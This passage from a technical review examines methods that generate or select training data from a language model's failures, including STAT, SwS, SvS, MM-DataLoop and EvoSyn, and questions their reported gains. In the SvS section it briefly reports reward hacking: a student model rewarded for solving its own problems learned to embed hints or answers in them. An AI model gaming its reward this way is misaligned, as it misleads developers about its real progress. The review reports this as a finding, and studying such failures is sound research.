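The researchers also continued training when a new test proved difficult. The test, MATH-perturb-hard, consists of MATH problems altered so that the original solution method no longer works. Llama-3.2-3B solved 12.2% of them at first, 13.3% after STAT-Sel and 14.7% after STAT-Syn.

They then built a new profile of missing skills from some of these altered problems and continued the training, still using problems from MATH or new ones based on it. This raised the student's score on MATH-perturb-hard by 3 to 4 points. The student never trained on the altered problems, so it could not have memorised them.

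But the experiment doesn't show that the new profile caused the gain. The students had also trained for longer, and the researchers don't report a version that continued for the same time with the old profile. MATH-perturb-hard also has only 279 problems, so a gain of 3 to 4 points would be about 8 to 11 problems even if all of them were used.

### How much depends on the student's own weaknesses?

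The profile in the main experiment came from 1,000 MATH test problems, and the MATH scores came from the other 4,000. As with EvalTree, this was a random split of one benchmark, so the profile shows which skills this particular test requires as well as which the student lacks. The similarity methods had the same advantage, so that advantage can't explain why STAT outperformed them. The other three training sets didn't use these 1,000 problems.

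He and colleagues also tried five learning rates for each method and kept the one with the highest accuracy on MATH, which may have raised all the MATH scores a little. They report one training run per method, so differences of a point or so could be due to chance.

A more important gap is that no student trained on another student's profile. Most of the missing skills were the same for Llama and Qwen, so general training in basic algebra might have worked as well as training based on each student's mistakes. Training Llama on the problems chosen for Qwen would be an easy way to test this. If Llama gained as much as it did from its own problems, developers could diagnose one student and reuse the data for others.

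All three students were also small, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. In *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a related method on two stronger students, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They measured each student's accuracy on every skill across 100,000 problems, then drew 1,000 of those problems for training, with solutions from a stronger model. The chance of drawing a skill was inversely proportional to the student's accuracy on it, so a skill with 30% accuracy was three times as likely to be drawn as one with 90%.

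On five sets of competition-style problems, the smaller student averaged 67.1% without training, 66.8% after training on 1,000 random problems and 67.3% after training on its weak skills. The larger student scored 66.7%, 68.1% and 68.5% under the same conditions. Training on weak skills thus beat training on random problems by only 0.5 and 0.4 points. Training on all 100,000 problems lowered both students' scores to about 58%, so they evidently had little to gain from this material.

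Zhang and colleagues got better results when each training solution began with a list of the skills it used. With these lists, the smaller student scored 68.4% after training on weak skills and 67.6% after training on random problems, while the larger one scored 69.5% and 69.4%. Almost all of the larger student's improvement over ordinary random training therefore came from listing the skills rather than choosing the weak ones. Their method relied on right and wrong answers instead of reading the students' working, so the results don't show that STAT would fail on these students, but they do suggest that gains as large as Llama-3.2-3B's may be hard to repeat with stronger ones.

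### Selection without named skills

Gradient-based selection chooses data without naming any skills, by estimating how much each training example would help with a target task. The best-known version is *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which starts with a few solved examples of the target task. At several points in a short trial run, it calculates u, the change that training on a candidate example would make to the model's weights, and g, the change that would most quickly reduce the error on a target example. The candidate's score is Σ η cos(u, g), where η is the learning rate at each point and the cosine is 1 when the two changes have the same direction. Training on the highest-scoring 5% of about 270,000 examples often worked better than training on all of them. But *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that random selection was competitive on a programming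 task when the training set was larger. It also found that with a different pool of candidates, methods based on embeddings or the model's internal states matched or outperformed LESS. *LESSER* (2026) reduces the computation by calculating gradients only for the model's output layer, with similar results.

He et al. object that LESS needs correct solutions for the target examples, and that lower error on written solutions doesn't always mean fewer mistakes when the model writes its own. However, they did not run LESS. In their experiments, STAT did better than a search for similar questions, which is a weaker baseline in many settings.

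Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, question whether skills named by another model are the right ones to use, since two student models may organise the same material differently. They recorded a student's internal activations while it processed mathematics solutions, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which those activations varied most. One direction in Llama3-8B separated symbol-heavy calculus from conceptual problems about subjects such as graphs, while one in Qwen2.5-3B separated symbolic calculus from strategy puzzles.

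Kang and colleagues trained the student briefly on 1,000 examples from each end of a direction to find out which kind of data helped. They then chose a full training set of 25,000 examples from the end that helped most. They report better results for Qwen2.5-3B with this method than with either version of STAT. The comparison is uneven because STAT's data had only 9,500 pairs and came from MATH, while theirs came from a newer collection of long solutions. They also used MATH-500, one of their final tests, to check that the short trials predicted the results of full training.

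Their method tests data in short training trials and doesn't use the model's failures. A trial directly measures whether the data helps, rather than predicting it from a diagnosis. But each option needs its own training run, and trials can only compare kinds of data that someone has already collected.

### Written error analyses in Instella-MoE

In September 2026, the chip maker AMD released Instella-MoE, a language model with 16 billion parameters that uses 2.8 billion of them for each token. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* how they chose the data for the last phase of its supervised fine-tuning. By then, the model had trained on about 2.9 million examples, and more of the same mixture was no longer improving it much.

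Instead of using a fixed list of skills, they had a language model describe each mistake in its own words:

1. The student tries a set of mathematics and programming problems. The mathematics problems come from AIME exams up to 2022. A judge model compares each reply with a reference answer.
2. For each wrong reply, the judge writes an analysis of what went wrong, which skills the student lacks and what training data would help.
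3. A larger model reads the analyses for each domain and turns them into about 25 search queries. Each query has a weight according to how often the problem occurs, and the weights add up to 1.
4. An embedding model finds the training examples closest to each query.

In one AIME problem, three corners chosen at random from a regular polygon with n corners form an obtuse triangle with probability 93/125, and the task is to add up all possible values of n. The values are 127 and 376, so the answer is 503. The student counted triangles in a hexagon by hand and never found a general formula. The judge recommended problems about triangles in regular polygons, with worked solutions that derive separate formulas for odd and even n.

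This analysis is more detailed than a label such as "combinatorics concepts", but it stays close to the original topic. Many of the search queries are also mainly about topics, such as coordinate geometry or counting divisors. If the student made an algebra mistake in an ellipse problem, this method could search for equations only if the judge recognised that the ellipse was incidental. The judge has one advantage over STAT's teacher in recognising this, because it sees the reference solution.

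The researchers used the searches for only part of the data. In mathematics and programming, they filled half of each domain's budget with random examples from that domain. The number of examples a query receives is

B × w × (1 − α)

where B is the domain's budget, w is the query's weight and α is the random share, which they set at 0.5. With a budget of 100,000 examples, a query with a weight of 0.02 would therefore find 1,000. For everything other than mathematics and programming, they chose the examples entirely at random. The searches thus supplied less than half of the 512,000 examples. Liu and colleagues kept the random share to preserve coverage and stop the data from collapsing onto a few topics.

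For comparison, they trained a second copy of the same model on 512,000 examples chosen uniformly from the same pool. The table shows scores on six of the eleven benchmarks and the average for all eleven. LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Benchmark | Uniform selection | Selection from error analyses |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 76.7 | 81.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.7 | 71.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 45.5 | 48.7 |
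| MMLU | 79.7 | 80.8 |
| MATH | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 78.0 | 77.5 |
| Average of all eleven | 72.9 | 74.4 |

The average rose by 1.5 points. Both copies started from the same model and were trained on the same number of examples from the same pool. Only the selection method differed, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between training sets from different sources. The student was much stronger than STAT's. It scored 94.8% on MATH with uniform selection, which left little room for improvement there.

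The AIME results show no clear pattern. The score rose by 3.6 points, or about one question, on the 2025 exam and fell slightly on the 2024 exam. Both exams also closely resemble the earlier AIME problems used to find the student's mistakes.

The largest gain was on IFEval, the instruction-following test, although the researchers had targeted only mathematics and programming. This may be because one of the programming queries was for tasks with strict output formats, including exact word counts and specific capitalisation, and IFEval checks similar instructions. Chance may also have played a part, since Liu and colleagues report one result for each way of choosing the data. The average gain on the other ten benchmarks was 1.2 points.

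The experiment tests the whole procedure, so it does not show how much the error analyses contribute. Training a third copy on examples similar to the failed problems themselves would show whether the analyses help. STAT-Sel had its clearest advantage over this kind of training, but with a much weaker student.

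## Reinforcement learning on problems written from failures: SwS

Unlike the fine-tuning in STAT and Instella-MoE, reinforcement learning needs problems that the student can sometimes solve. SwS, a method from 2025, therefore uses failed problems to decide which new problems to write, then trains the student on the new ones it can sometimes solve.

### Why eight wrong answers give no signal

SwS uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular training algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. GRPO then scores each answer against the others in its group, which often consists of eight answers to the same problem:

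score = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with positive scores more probable and answers with negative scores less probable.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the rewards, their average and their standard deviation are all 0. Training software treats the resulting 0/0 as a score of zero, so there is nothing to reinforce. Eight right answers also give no signal, because every reward again equals the average.

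Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how often this happens. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem and makes G attempts, the chance of getting no signal is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight attempts, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of more than 200,000 mathematics problems, using the success rates of Llama 3.1 8B. They found that 44% of the problems would give no signal with eight attempts each. Making 64 attempts would reduce that share to 17% but take eight times as much compute. *AutoScaffold* (2026) describes a training run in which 575 of 2,560 problems had eight wrong answers and 156 had eight right ones.

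Further training does not necessarily teach the model to solve the problems it failed. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) tracked 147 problems that a small Qwen model could not solve, and the great majority were still unsolved after 1,200 steps of GRPO. Other algorithms can learn from a group of answers that are all wrong. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) describes one that scores every wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. This makes the model less likely to repeat its wrong answers, but there is still no right answer to reinforce.

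### How SwS writes new problems

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, trained four models from the Qwen2.5 family with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The method works as follows:

1. The student trains with GRPO for 200 steps on an initial set of problems. For the models up to 7B, these are 12,000 problems from MATH. The software records how often the student solves each problem on each pass through the set.
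2. A problem counts as a weakness if the student never solved it on at least 50% of its attempts in any pass, and if its success rate also fell over time.
3. Llama 3.3 70B lists the mathematical concepts behind each of these problems. Software then combines concepts from the same category, such as geometry, favouring ones that often appear together or have similar meanings.
4. Llama writes a new problem for each combination. Llama and another large model rate the problems several times, and the researchers drop any problem with a "bad" rating or too few "perfect" ones.
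5. A model trained for mathematical reasoning solves each new problem several times. Its most common answer becomes the answer key, provided that at least half of the attempts agree on it.
6. The student tries each problem, and the researchers keep those it solves on 25% to 75% of its attempts.
7. The student trains for another 600 steps on the original problems plus 40,000 new ones.

The preliminary training filters out shallow failures. Before it, a model may fail a problem because it isn't used to the required answer format, and it quickly learns to solve many such problems. The problems it still fails are more likely to need new material. For the 32B model, 1,905 of the 17,545 problems in the initial set counted as weaknesses.

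The formula in the paper counts a problem as a weakness only if the student's success rate trends downward. A problem the student solves on three of eight attempts, then two, then one, qualifies, but a problem it fails on all eight every time doesn't, because the trend is flat. Liang and colleagues nevertheless say that the rule includes problems the model consistently fails, so their software may treat a flat trend as a downward one. The trend is also noisy, since a problem with a constant 10% chance of success will often show a decline by chance.

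### Dividing the budget between categories

SwS writes more problems for the categories in which the student failed more often. If F is a category's failure rate, the number of concept combinations it receives is

total budget × F / (sum of F over all categories)

Suppose the student's failure rates are 30% in geometry, 20% in algebra and 10% in number theory, and the budget is 6,000 problems. The rates add up to 60%, so geometry gets 6,000 × 30/60 = 3,000 problems, algebra gets 2,000 and number theory gets 1,000.

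The size of a category doesn't affect how many new problems it gets. If the student failed 30 of 100 geometry problems and 400 of 4,000 number theory problems, geometry would still get three times as many new problems, because its failure rate is three times as high. STAT's profile of missing skills counts failures instead, so it would favour number theory. SwS also has only seven categories, which are much broader than STAT's skills. A weakness in one part of algebra therefore affects the budget for all of algebra, although the concepts still come from the failed problems.

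### What the difficulty filter removes

The last filter keeps problems that are likely to give GRPO a signal. If the student solves a problem 25% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 90% chance of giving a signal. Across the four students, about 35% of the generated problems had solve rates in the range the researchers used.

The filter also removes some faulty problems. In one example from the paper, D is the midpoint of side BC of a triangle, but BD is 3 longer than DC, which is impossible. The answer key gave 15/2 for the length of AD. The student never produced that answer, so the filter would have removed the problem.

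Liang and colleagues present another problem as hard but valid, and the student's answer was marked correct on 6.25% of attempts. The problem asks for the radius of a triangle's inscribed circle, given that the line from the circle's centre to another point is tangent to the circle. No line through a circle's centre can be tangent to that circle, so this problem is impossible too, and the student must have matched the answer key by accident. The 25% minimum would exclude it, but it shows why the hardest synthetic problems are also the most likely to be flawed.

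To measure how filtering affects the accuracy of answer keys, the researchers ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH test problems with known answers. Its single answers were right 80.6% of the time, and its most common answers were right 85.4% of the time. Keeping only problems where more than half of its answers agreed left 444 problems, with 94.4% of the answers right. Also requiring the student to give the same answer as Qwen on at least 25% of its attempts left 407 problems, with 97.5% right. Agreement between the two models is a useful check because two models rarely make the same mistake. But Qwen may have seen MATH problems before, so its answers to new problems could be less reliable.

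### How large is the gain?

Each student's control model also began with the preliminary training, then trained on the original problems alone for as many further steps as SwS trained on the larger set. Liang and colleagues tested both on eight benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC and the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025. They report that SwS outscored the control by an average of 10.0 points for the 7B model and 7.7 points for the 32B model.

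Those averages use one attempt at each of the 30 questions in an AIME exam, so luck can change the score a lot. On AIME 2025, the 32B control got 2 questions right (6.7%) and the SwS model got 12 (40.0%). This 33.3-point gap accounts for 4.2 points of the 7.7-point gap in the overall average. The paper also reports averages over 32 attempts per question, where the SwS model scored 31.8% and the control scored 24.6%, so the control's 6.7% was bad luck.

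The table shows the gains with the single AIME runs and with the 32-run averages in their place.

| Student | Control | SwS | Reported gain | Gain with 32-run AIME averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.9 | 58.3 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.7 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

The AMC scores also come from single runs, on 40 questions, and there are no 32-run averages for them. The 7B model gained 22.5 points on AMC, or nine questions. Without AMC, its average gain falls to 6.2 points, while the 32B model's average gain barely changes, at 4.2 points.

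These gains are still substantial and also appear on larger tests. The 7B model scored 8.0 percentage points higher on the 675 questions from OlympiadBench and 8.3 points higher on the 385 from the Chinese university entrance exam. But the control trained for 600 more steps on 12,000 problems it had already seen, while the SwS model got 40,000 new ones. Any large supply of suitable new problems might have helped, whether or not it targeted the model's weaknesses.

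### Does targeting weaknesses matter?

Liang and colleagues tested this with existing problems. They took the 915 MATH problems that counted as weaknesses for the 7B model and found the 40,000 most similar problems in Big-Math, dividing them among the categories with the same budget rule. They trained one copy of the model on these problems and another on 40,000 random problems from Big-Math. The copy trained on the selected problems was more accurate, both on all the benchmarks together and on the competition problems.

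The random problems were also easier, and the student soon solved many of them on every attempt, after which they gave no training signal. Problems similar to failures are likely to be hard regardless of topic, so the experiment doesn't show whether the student needed those topics or just harder problems. Training a third copy on random problems of the same difficulty would distinguish the two explanations.

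A separate experiment shows that difficulty alone affects training. The researchers sorted synthetic problems by how often the student solved them in eight attempts, and trained on 40,000 from each level for 200 steps. Easy problems, with five to seven successes, gave the fastest improvement at first, but then progress stopped. Harder ones, with one to four successes, gave slower gains that lasted longer. GRPO's formula would predict this, because easy problems soon reach eight successes out of eight.

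The problems the 7B model had failed in its preliminary training provide more direct evidence of repair. The SwS model solved 20% more of them than the control did in intermediate algebra, and 5% more in both geometry and precalculus. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference, because it would help both models equally. Extra repetition can't explain it either, because both models continued to train on these problems, but the SwS model trained on each one only about a quarter as often. It evidently learned something from the new problems that helped with the old ones, mainly in intermediate algebra.

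### Weaker teachers and self-teaching

A developer of a leading model may have no stronger model to supply the answer keys. Liang and colleagues therefore tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as a "weak teacher" for their 7B student. After training, the student's accuracy rose from 92.0% to 93.6% on GSM8K and from 13.8% to 17.5% on AIME 2024.

The teacher was weaker than the student only in some respects. It scored 7.2% on AIME, about half the student's score, and was 3.8 points worse at geometry. But it was better on GSM8K and in the other six categories of MATH, by as much as ten points in counting and probability. The experiment therefore shows that a student can learn from a teacher with different strengths, but not that it can learn from one that is weaker overall.

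In another test, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did every step itself, including writing the problems, rating them and working out the answers. It gained an average of 1.2 points over the control. Its single-run scores on AIME did not change, but its 32-run averages fell from 21.6% to 19.8% on the 2024 exam and from 22.3% to 17.8% on the 2025 exam. Using these averages instead of the single-run scores reduces the overall gain to 0.4 points.

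The model rated its own problems generously and solved nearly half of them on every attempt. A model may also be unable to produce reliable answers to problems hard enough for it to learn from. Most of the benefit of SwS may therefore depend on help from other models, even though the student never trains on their written solutions.

### Had Qwen2.5 seen the test questions?

All the student models in these experiments came from the Qwen2.5 family, whose original training data may have included some of the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of a question and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-7B, the model SwS started from, did this for 21.2% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 54.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

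Reinforcement learning can make such memories more useful. When Wu and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, its score on MATH-500 still rose noticeably. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards reliably improved its score, but random rewards did not. Memory could explain this difference, though part of the rise on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the answer format.

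*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of the same model after training with bad rewards. The answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to the model, while the text as a whole became less predictable. This fits recall better than improved reasoning. Llama did not show this pattern.

*How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) points out that a model can sometimes pass the completion test without having memorised the question, by guessing the rest from its opening and the usual style of the exam. The paper compares Qwen2.5 with models from other families and still finds a signal specific to Qwen2.5, but it doesn't settle how much Qwen2.5 had memorised.

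The SwS model and its control had memorised the same test material before training, so contamination can explain the difference between them only if the new problems made recall easier. In that case, the gains should be largest on the tests Qwen2.5 had memorised best. The table compares gains with memorisation for the 7B model, using 32-run averages for AIME. Minerva is a set of 272 mathematics and science problems.

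| Test | Questions completed exactly (%) | Gain from SwS (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AMC | 33.7 | 22.5 |
| MATH-500 | 21.2 | 4.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 12.0 |

Apart from the noisy AMC result, the gains were larger on the tests with little sign of memorisation. Minerva is doubtful, because Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated after seeing large gains there from bad rewards. AIME 2025 is the least likely to have been memorised because, as Zhang and colleagues note in their work on misleading hints, it took place in February 2025, five months after Alibaba released Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The gain of 12.0 points there, from 6.5% to 18.5%, is good evidence that SwS improved more than recall, but it amounts to only between three and four questions. A test on models from another family would be more convincing.

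### Later methods: SvS, hints and coding agents

*Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor called SvS, in which the student writes new problems throughout training, without a teacher. When the student solves a problem only occasionally, it writes a new problem to fit one of its correct solutions. The new problem should have the same answer as the original, so nobody has to work out a new one.

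At first, the researchers rewarded the student whenever it could solve the new problem it had written. The student learned to put large hints, or even the answer, into the question. The researchers then rewarded it only for problems it solved on some attempts but not too many, much like SwS's difficulty filter.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on about 17,000 competition problems, averaged 22.5% on six sets of difficult problems, with 32 attempts at each question. With SvS, it averaged 27.9%. A version of SvS that rewrote easier problems reached only 22.8%, which suggests that the choice of problems matters as well as the extra data. Another model, trained in the ordinary way until it had seen as many examples as the SvS model, scored 24.6%.

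For each of these models, the researchers reported results from the point in training with the best AIME scores, and AIME made up two of the six sets. On the other four, SvS averaged 22.0%, compared with 21.2% for the longer ordinary training and 19.4% for the version with easier problems. SvS therefore keeps most of its advantage over the version with easier problems, but its advantage over longer training becomes small.

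With SvS, the model also overfitted to the form of the answers. All the training problems had whole-number answers, and the model scored 75.6% on MATH-500, which also includes other kinds of answers, compared with 87.0% after ordinary training. Adding 8,000 problems with other kinds of answers raised the score to 88.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on MATH, averaged 51.8% over six benchmarks with SvS and 49.4% with ordinary reinforcement learning, which partly addresses the doubts about Qwen2.5.

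Since SvS needs a correct solution to start from, it can't use problems the student always fails. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* instead gives the student part of a stronger model's solution as a hint. Of the problems the small Qwen model had previously failed to solve, it solved 2.2% at least once in eight attempts without hints, and 85.4% with the most guidance. The student can then practise on the failed problem itself, although it still has to learn to solve it without the hint.

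*SWE-growth* (2026), a method for training coding agents, first fine-tunes the student on tasks that the student fails on every attempt but a teacher solves at least half the time, then trains it with GRPO. With eight attempts per task, the student reached 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, after its last round of training. It reached 29.2% when trained on tasks it generated and attempted alone, and 30.1% with a teacher added to that method.

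## Repeating the cycle automatically: MM-DataLoop, EvoSyn and RSIBench-Data

STAT and SwS look for a student's weaknesses once or twice, then train the student on data meant to fix them. In several systems from 2026, a language model repeats this cycle many times, using each round's results to plan the next round's data. The extra rounds give developers more chances to find a good training set, but also increase the risk of choosing one that only looks good.

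### MM-DataLoop: 34 rounds of changes

Peng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *MM-DataLoop*, used such a cycle at Alibaba to choose training data for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that accepts images and text. Each round has six stages:

1. Observe: run the model on five benchmarks and collect its errors.
2. Diagnose: a language model sorts the errors under five labels. They cover wrong answer formats, claims the image doesn't support, skipped reasoning steps, changes in answer length, and a poor mix of tasks in the training data.
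3. Plan: the language model proposes changes to the data, based on the errors, earlier scores and a list of rules from previous rounds.
4. Execute: scripts build the new training set, and the student trains on it.
5. Verify: run the trained student on the same five benchmarks.
6. Reflect: record the result, and add, narrow or retire a rule if the result calls for it.

The researchers also helped choose the changes, so the cycle was not fully automatic. Every round started from the original model and trained a new adapter, a small set of extra weights. Only the data and the rules carried over, so a bad round couldn't damage the next one.

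The table shows the average score on the five benchmarks, in per cent.

| Round | Change in the training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| – | Original model, no training | 57.72 |
| 1 | First mixture | 54.97 |
| 2 | Added 30,000 long image descriptions | 44.70 |
| 3 | An error put image markers in the wrong place | 44.97 |
| 5, 6, 7 | Moved the mixture step by step towards mathematics | 57.97, 58.52, 58.89 |
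| 8 | Added step-by-step solutions | 58.68 |
| 9 | Shortened those solutions | 59.08 |
| 14 | Added 1,600 questions that need calculations from charts | 59.82 |
| 15 | Removed eight subsets of a mathematics collection | 61.19 |
| 16 | Removed three more subsets | 60.51 |
| 17 | Applied round 15's filter to a larger pool | 62.04 |
| 19 | Added 15,000 long reasoning examples | 61.29 |
| 20 | Added 2,800 synthetic multiple-choice questions | 61.76 |
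| 22 | Removed examples that included questions about maps | 61.40 |
| 23 | Removed the 31% of examples whose answers a checking model rejected | 62.46 |
| 24 | Restored 2,449 map questions | 62.10 |
| 25 | Added 3,100 more chart questions | 62.21 |
| 26 | Replaced 8,999 geometry answers with worked solutions | 62.02 |
| 27, 28, 29 | Removed different groups of examples that the image alone could not answer | 62.36, 61.90, 62.95 |
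| 30 | Extended round 29's filter | 62.42 |
| 31 | Removed all of ScienceQA, a set of school science questions | 61.10 |
| 32 | Enlarged the geometry images | 62.99 |
| 33 | Mixed enlarged and original geometry images | 63.04 |
| 34 | Enlarged more of the images | 62.62 |

The table leaves out round 4, which scored 48.21, and rounds 10 to 13, 18 and 21, which each moved the score by less than half a point. A round did not always build on the one before it. Rounds 27 to 29, for example, each changed round 23's data in a different way.

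Fewer than half of the rounds set a new record, and the first four left the model worse than it was without training. After round 3, the researchers added an automatic check for misplaced image markers, and that error did not come back. An early attempt to rewrite answers changed about 87% of them, so in round 23 the researchers kept the original answers and deleted the doubtful examples instead. A language model also gave misleading quality ratings, marking 82.6% of 192,000 mathematics examples as poor, apparently because their answers were short.

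Peng and colleagues also tested whether the guidance helped. Starting from round 23's data, they compared the next eight guided rounds with two sets of eight random changes, made without access to earlier scores. The guided rounds averaged 62.13, and the random sets averaged 62.35 and 62.24. The best guided round scored 62.95, and the best random one scored 62.73. None of these differences was statistically significant. All three averages were below round 23's score of 62.46, so a typical change made the data slightly worse, with or without a diagnosis of the errors.

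Round 29, which removed 9,967 ScienceQA examples that a checking model had flagged, scored 0.49 points higher than round 23. Peng and colleagues also tried removing the same number of examples at random three times, and scored 62.93, 62.87 and 62.42. The average of these scores is 0.28 points above round 23, so more than half of the gain did not depend on which examples were removed.

Larger choices about the data mattered more. Training on the full pool of 497,000 examples gave a score of 60.10, while training on the 141,000 examples from round 29 gave 62.95 with a third as many training steps.

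The final gain of 5.3 points was also uneven. The score on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, rose from 55.1% to 73.5%, which accounts for more than two thirds of the gain. Scores on MMMU (university-level questions) and MathVista (mathematics with pictures) fell by about half a point each. The researchers also found that in round 29, accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 points in the four groups of questions that offer answer options and fell by 2.1 points in the five groups that require a free or numerical answer. Some of the improvement may therefore be skill at the multiple-choice format.

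### EvoSyn: from writing to reading

Yang, Ping and colleagues built EvoSyn for agents that use software tools (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2026). They tested it on customer service tasks from τ²-Bench and on CAR-Bench, where an assistant operates a car's climate control, windows and navigation.

EvoSyn keeps a list of properties that a practice task can have, such as the type of request or the order in which the agent must use its tools. One language model decides how many tasks of each kind to produce, and others plan and write them. A teacher model solves the tasks. Software then replays each solution and keeps only those that succeed. The student model trains on all the solutions collected so far and then attempts a separate set of diagnostic tasks.

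Another model, the Reflector, looks for patterns in the failures. If an existing property describes the weakness, EvoSyn can produce more tasks of that kind. Otherwise, the Reflector can add one new property per round. For example, if the list of properties contains only topics, EvoSyn can't use it to request tasks that need many steps.

CAR-Bench shows how this worked over three rounds. An agent can read information, such as the current route, or make a change, such as closing a window.

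- After round 1, the student failed 92% of the tasks that needed five or more writing actions. The Reflector added the number of writing actions as a property, and the share of training tasks with several such actions rose from 23% to 57%.
- After round 2, the failure rate on tasks with five or more writing actions had dropped to 53%. The student now failed 63% of the tasks that required three or four reading actions, and such tasks made up only 3.9% of the training data. The Reflector added the number of reading actions, and the average training task in round 3 had about five of them, compared with one in round 2.
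- After round 3, success on tasks with several reading actions had risen from 41% to about 62%. Success on navigation tasks had risen from 46% to 61%.

Scores rose on all five kinds of task that EvoSyn targeted in these two transitions. Some of that rise is regression to the mean, because EvoSyn chose these kinds for their low scores, and each score may come from a small group of attempts. The reported percentages would fit groups of only 18 to 54.

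For comparison, Yang and colleagues started from the same first-round data and ran two more rounds without changing the plan. The student's overall success rate on CAR-Bench went from 60.7% to 62.7% and then 61.3%. With EvoSyn, it went from 60.7% to 65.5% and then 72.6%. This supports the use of feedback, but EvoSyn's student also ended with more data, 1,996 examples compared with 1,287. The size of EvoSyn's gain in each round is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 2 and 12 points instead of 4.8 and 7.1.

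Most of the improvement came before there was any feedback. Averaged over CAR-Bench and three areas of customer service, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 39.4% to 70.9% after the first round, with Claude Opus 4.5 writing the tasks, and to 77.8% after the later rounds. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from practising in these environments with a strong teacher.

Yang and colleagues also asked a language model to suggest new properties without showing it any failures. It proposed six, including reasoning about time, but none was the number of reading or writing actions. They score this as zero out of six, compared with two out of two for the Reflector. However, the two "correct" properties were the ones the Reflector had chosen, and nobody trained a student on the other six. The test shows that the failures changed the plan, but not that the other properties would have been worse.

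### Tracing errors to combinations of operations

A model may fail for reasons other than its data. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes an example from Baidu. After further training, a model improved on 15 of 16 benchmarks, but its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 47.3% to 25.1%, so it seemed to have become worse at reasoning.

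On questions with a fixed set of options, the retrained model began with the right answer 69% of the time, up from 50%. But it often kept writing after the answer, and the scoring software rejected most of these replies. The training software had been ignoring the marker at the end of each document, so the model hadn't learned when to stop. Correcting this raised the BBH score to 66.4% with no change to the data. A system that could only change the data might have spent many rounds writing reasoning problems for this model.

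In a second case, the data did appear to be the problem. Li and colleagues labelled 9,304 mathematics problems with the operations needed to solve them, such as arithmetic, counting, forming an equation or keeping track of several conditions. The model solved 74% of the problems that needed only arithmetic, but 27% of those that also required it to match concepts, form equations, transform symbols and link several steps.

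To find out whether operations interfere with each other, they compared the model's accuracy on combinations:

interference = change with both − (change with the first + change with the second)

Each change is relative to accuracy on all problems that include a starting operation, such as counting. Suppose a model solves 50% of counting problems, 40% of those that also need an equation, and 45% of those that also need a comparison. The changes are −20% and −10%, so needing both should change accuracy by about −30%, to 35%. If the real accuracy is 20%, the change is −60% and the interference is −30 points. The measured interference for counting with equations and comparisons was −42.7 points.

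Li and colleagues gave each combination a weakness score based on its error rate, its effect in pairs and its interference. They then trained two copies of the model on 100 billion tokens each, including 10 billion sampled from the same pool of synthetic mathematics problems. One copy received an untargeted sample, while the other's sample favoured problems with the weak combinations.

The targeted copy did better on the hardest tests. With 128 attempts per question, it solved 8 of the 30 questions at least once on each of AIME 2025 and AIME 2026, while the untargeted copy solved 2 on each. Its chance of success on a single attempt was still below 1%, so the training mostly helped it solve more questions occasionally, not reliably.

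The researchers also checked whether the gains came from the combinations they had targeted. On MATH-500, again with 128 attempts, accuracy rose by an average of 3.6 points on the ten weakest pairs of operations and 4.5 points on the ten weakest sets of three. But it rose by 3.8 points on the whole test, so the gain was hardly concentrated in the targeted combinations.

With one attempt per question, the targeted pairs gained 0.16 points and the targeted triples 0.19 on the three benchmarks used for the diagnosis. Weighting each benchmark by its number of problems gives an overall gain of about 0.24 points, slightly more than in the targeted groups. These groups overlap and cover a large part of each test, so a difference between their gains and the overall gain would be hard to detect. Still, a general benefit from harder problems explains the results at least as well as a repair of particular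 combinations does. Li and colleagues went through the cycle only once for each problem, so they did not test whether further rounds would help.

### How well agents do this work

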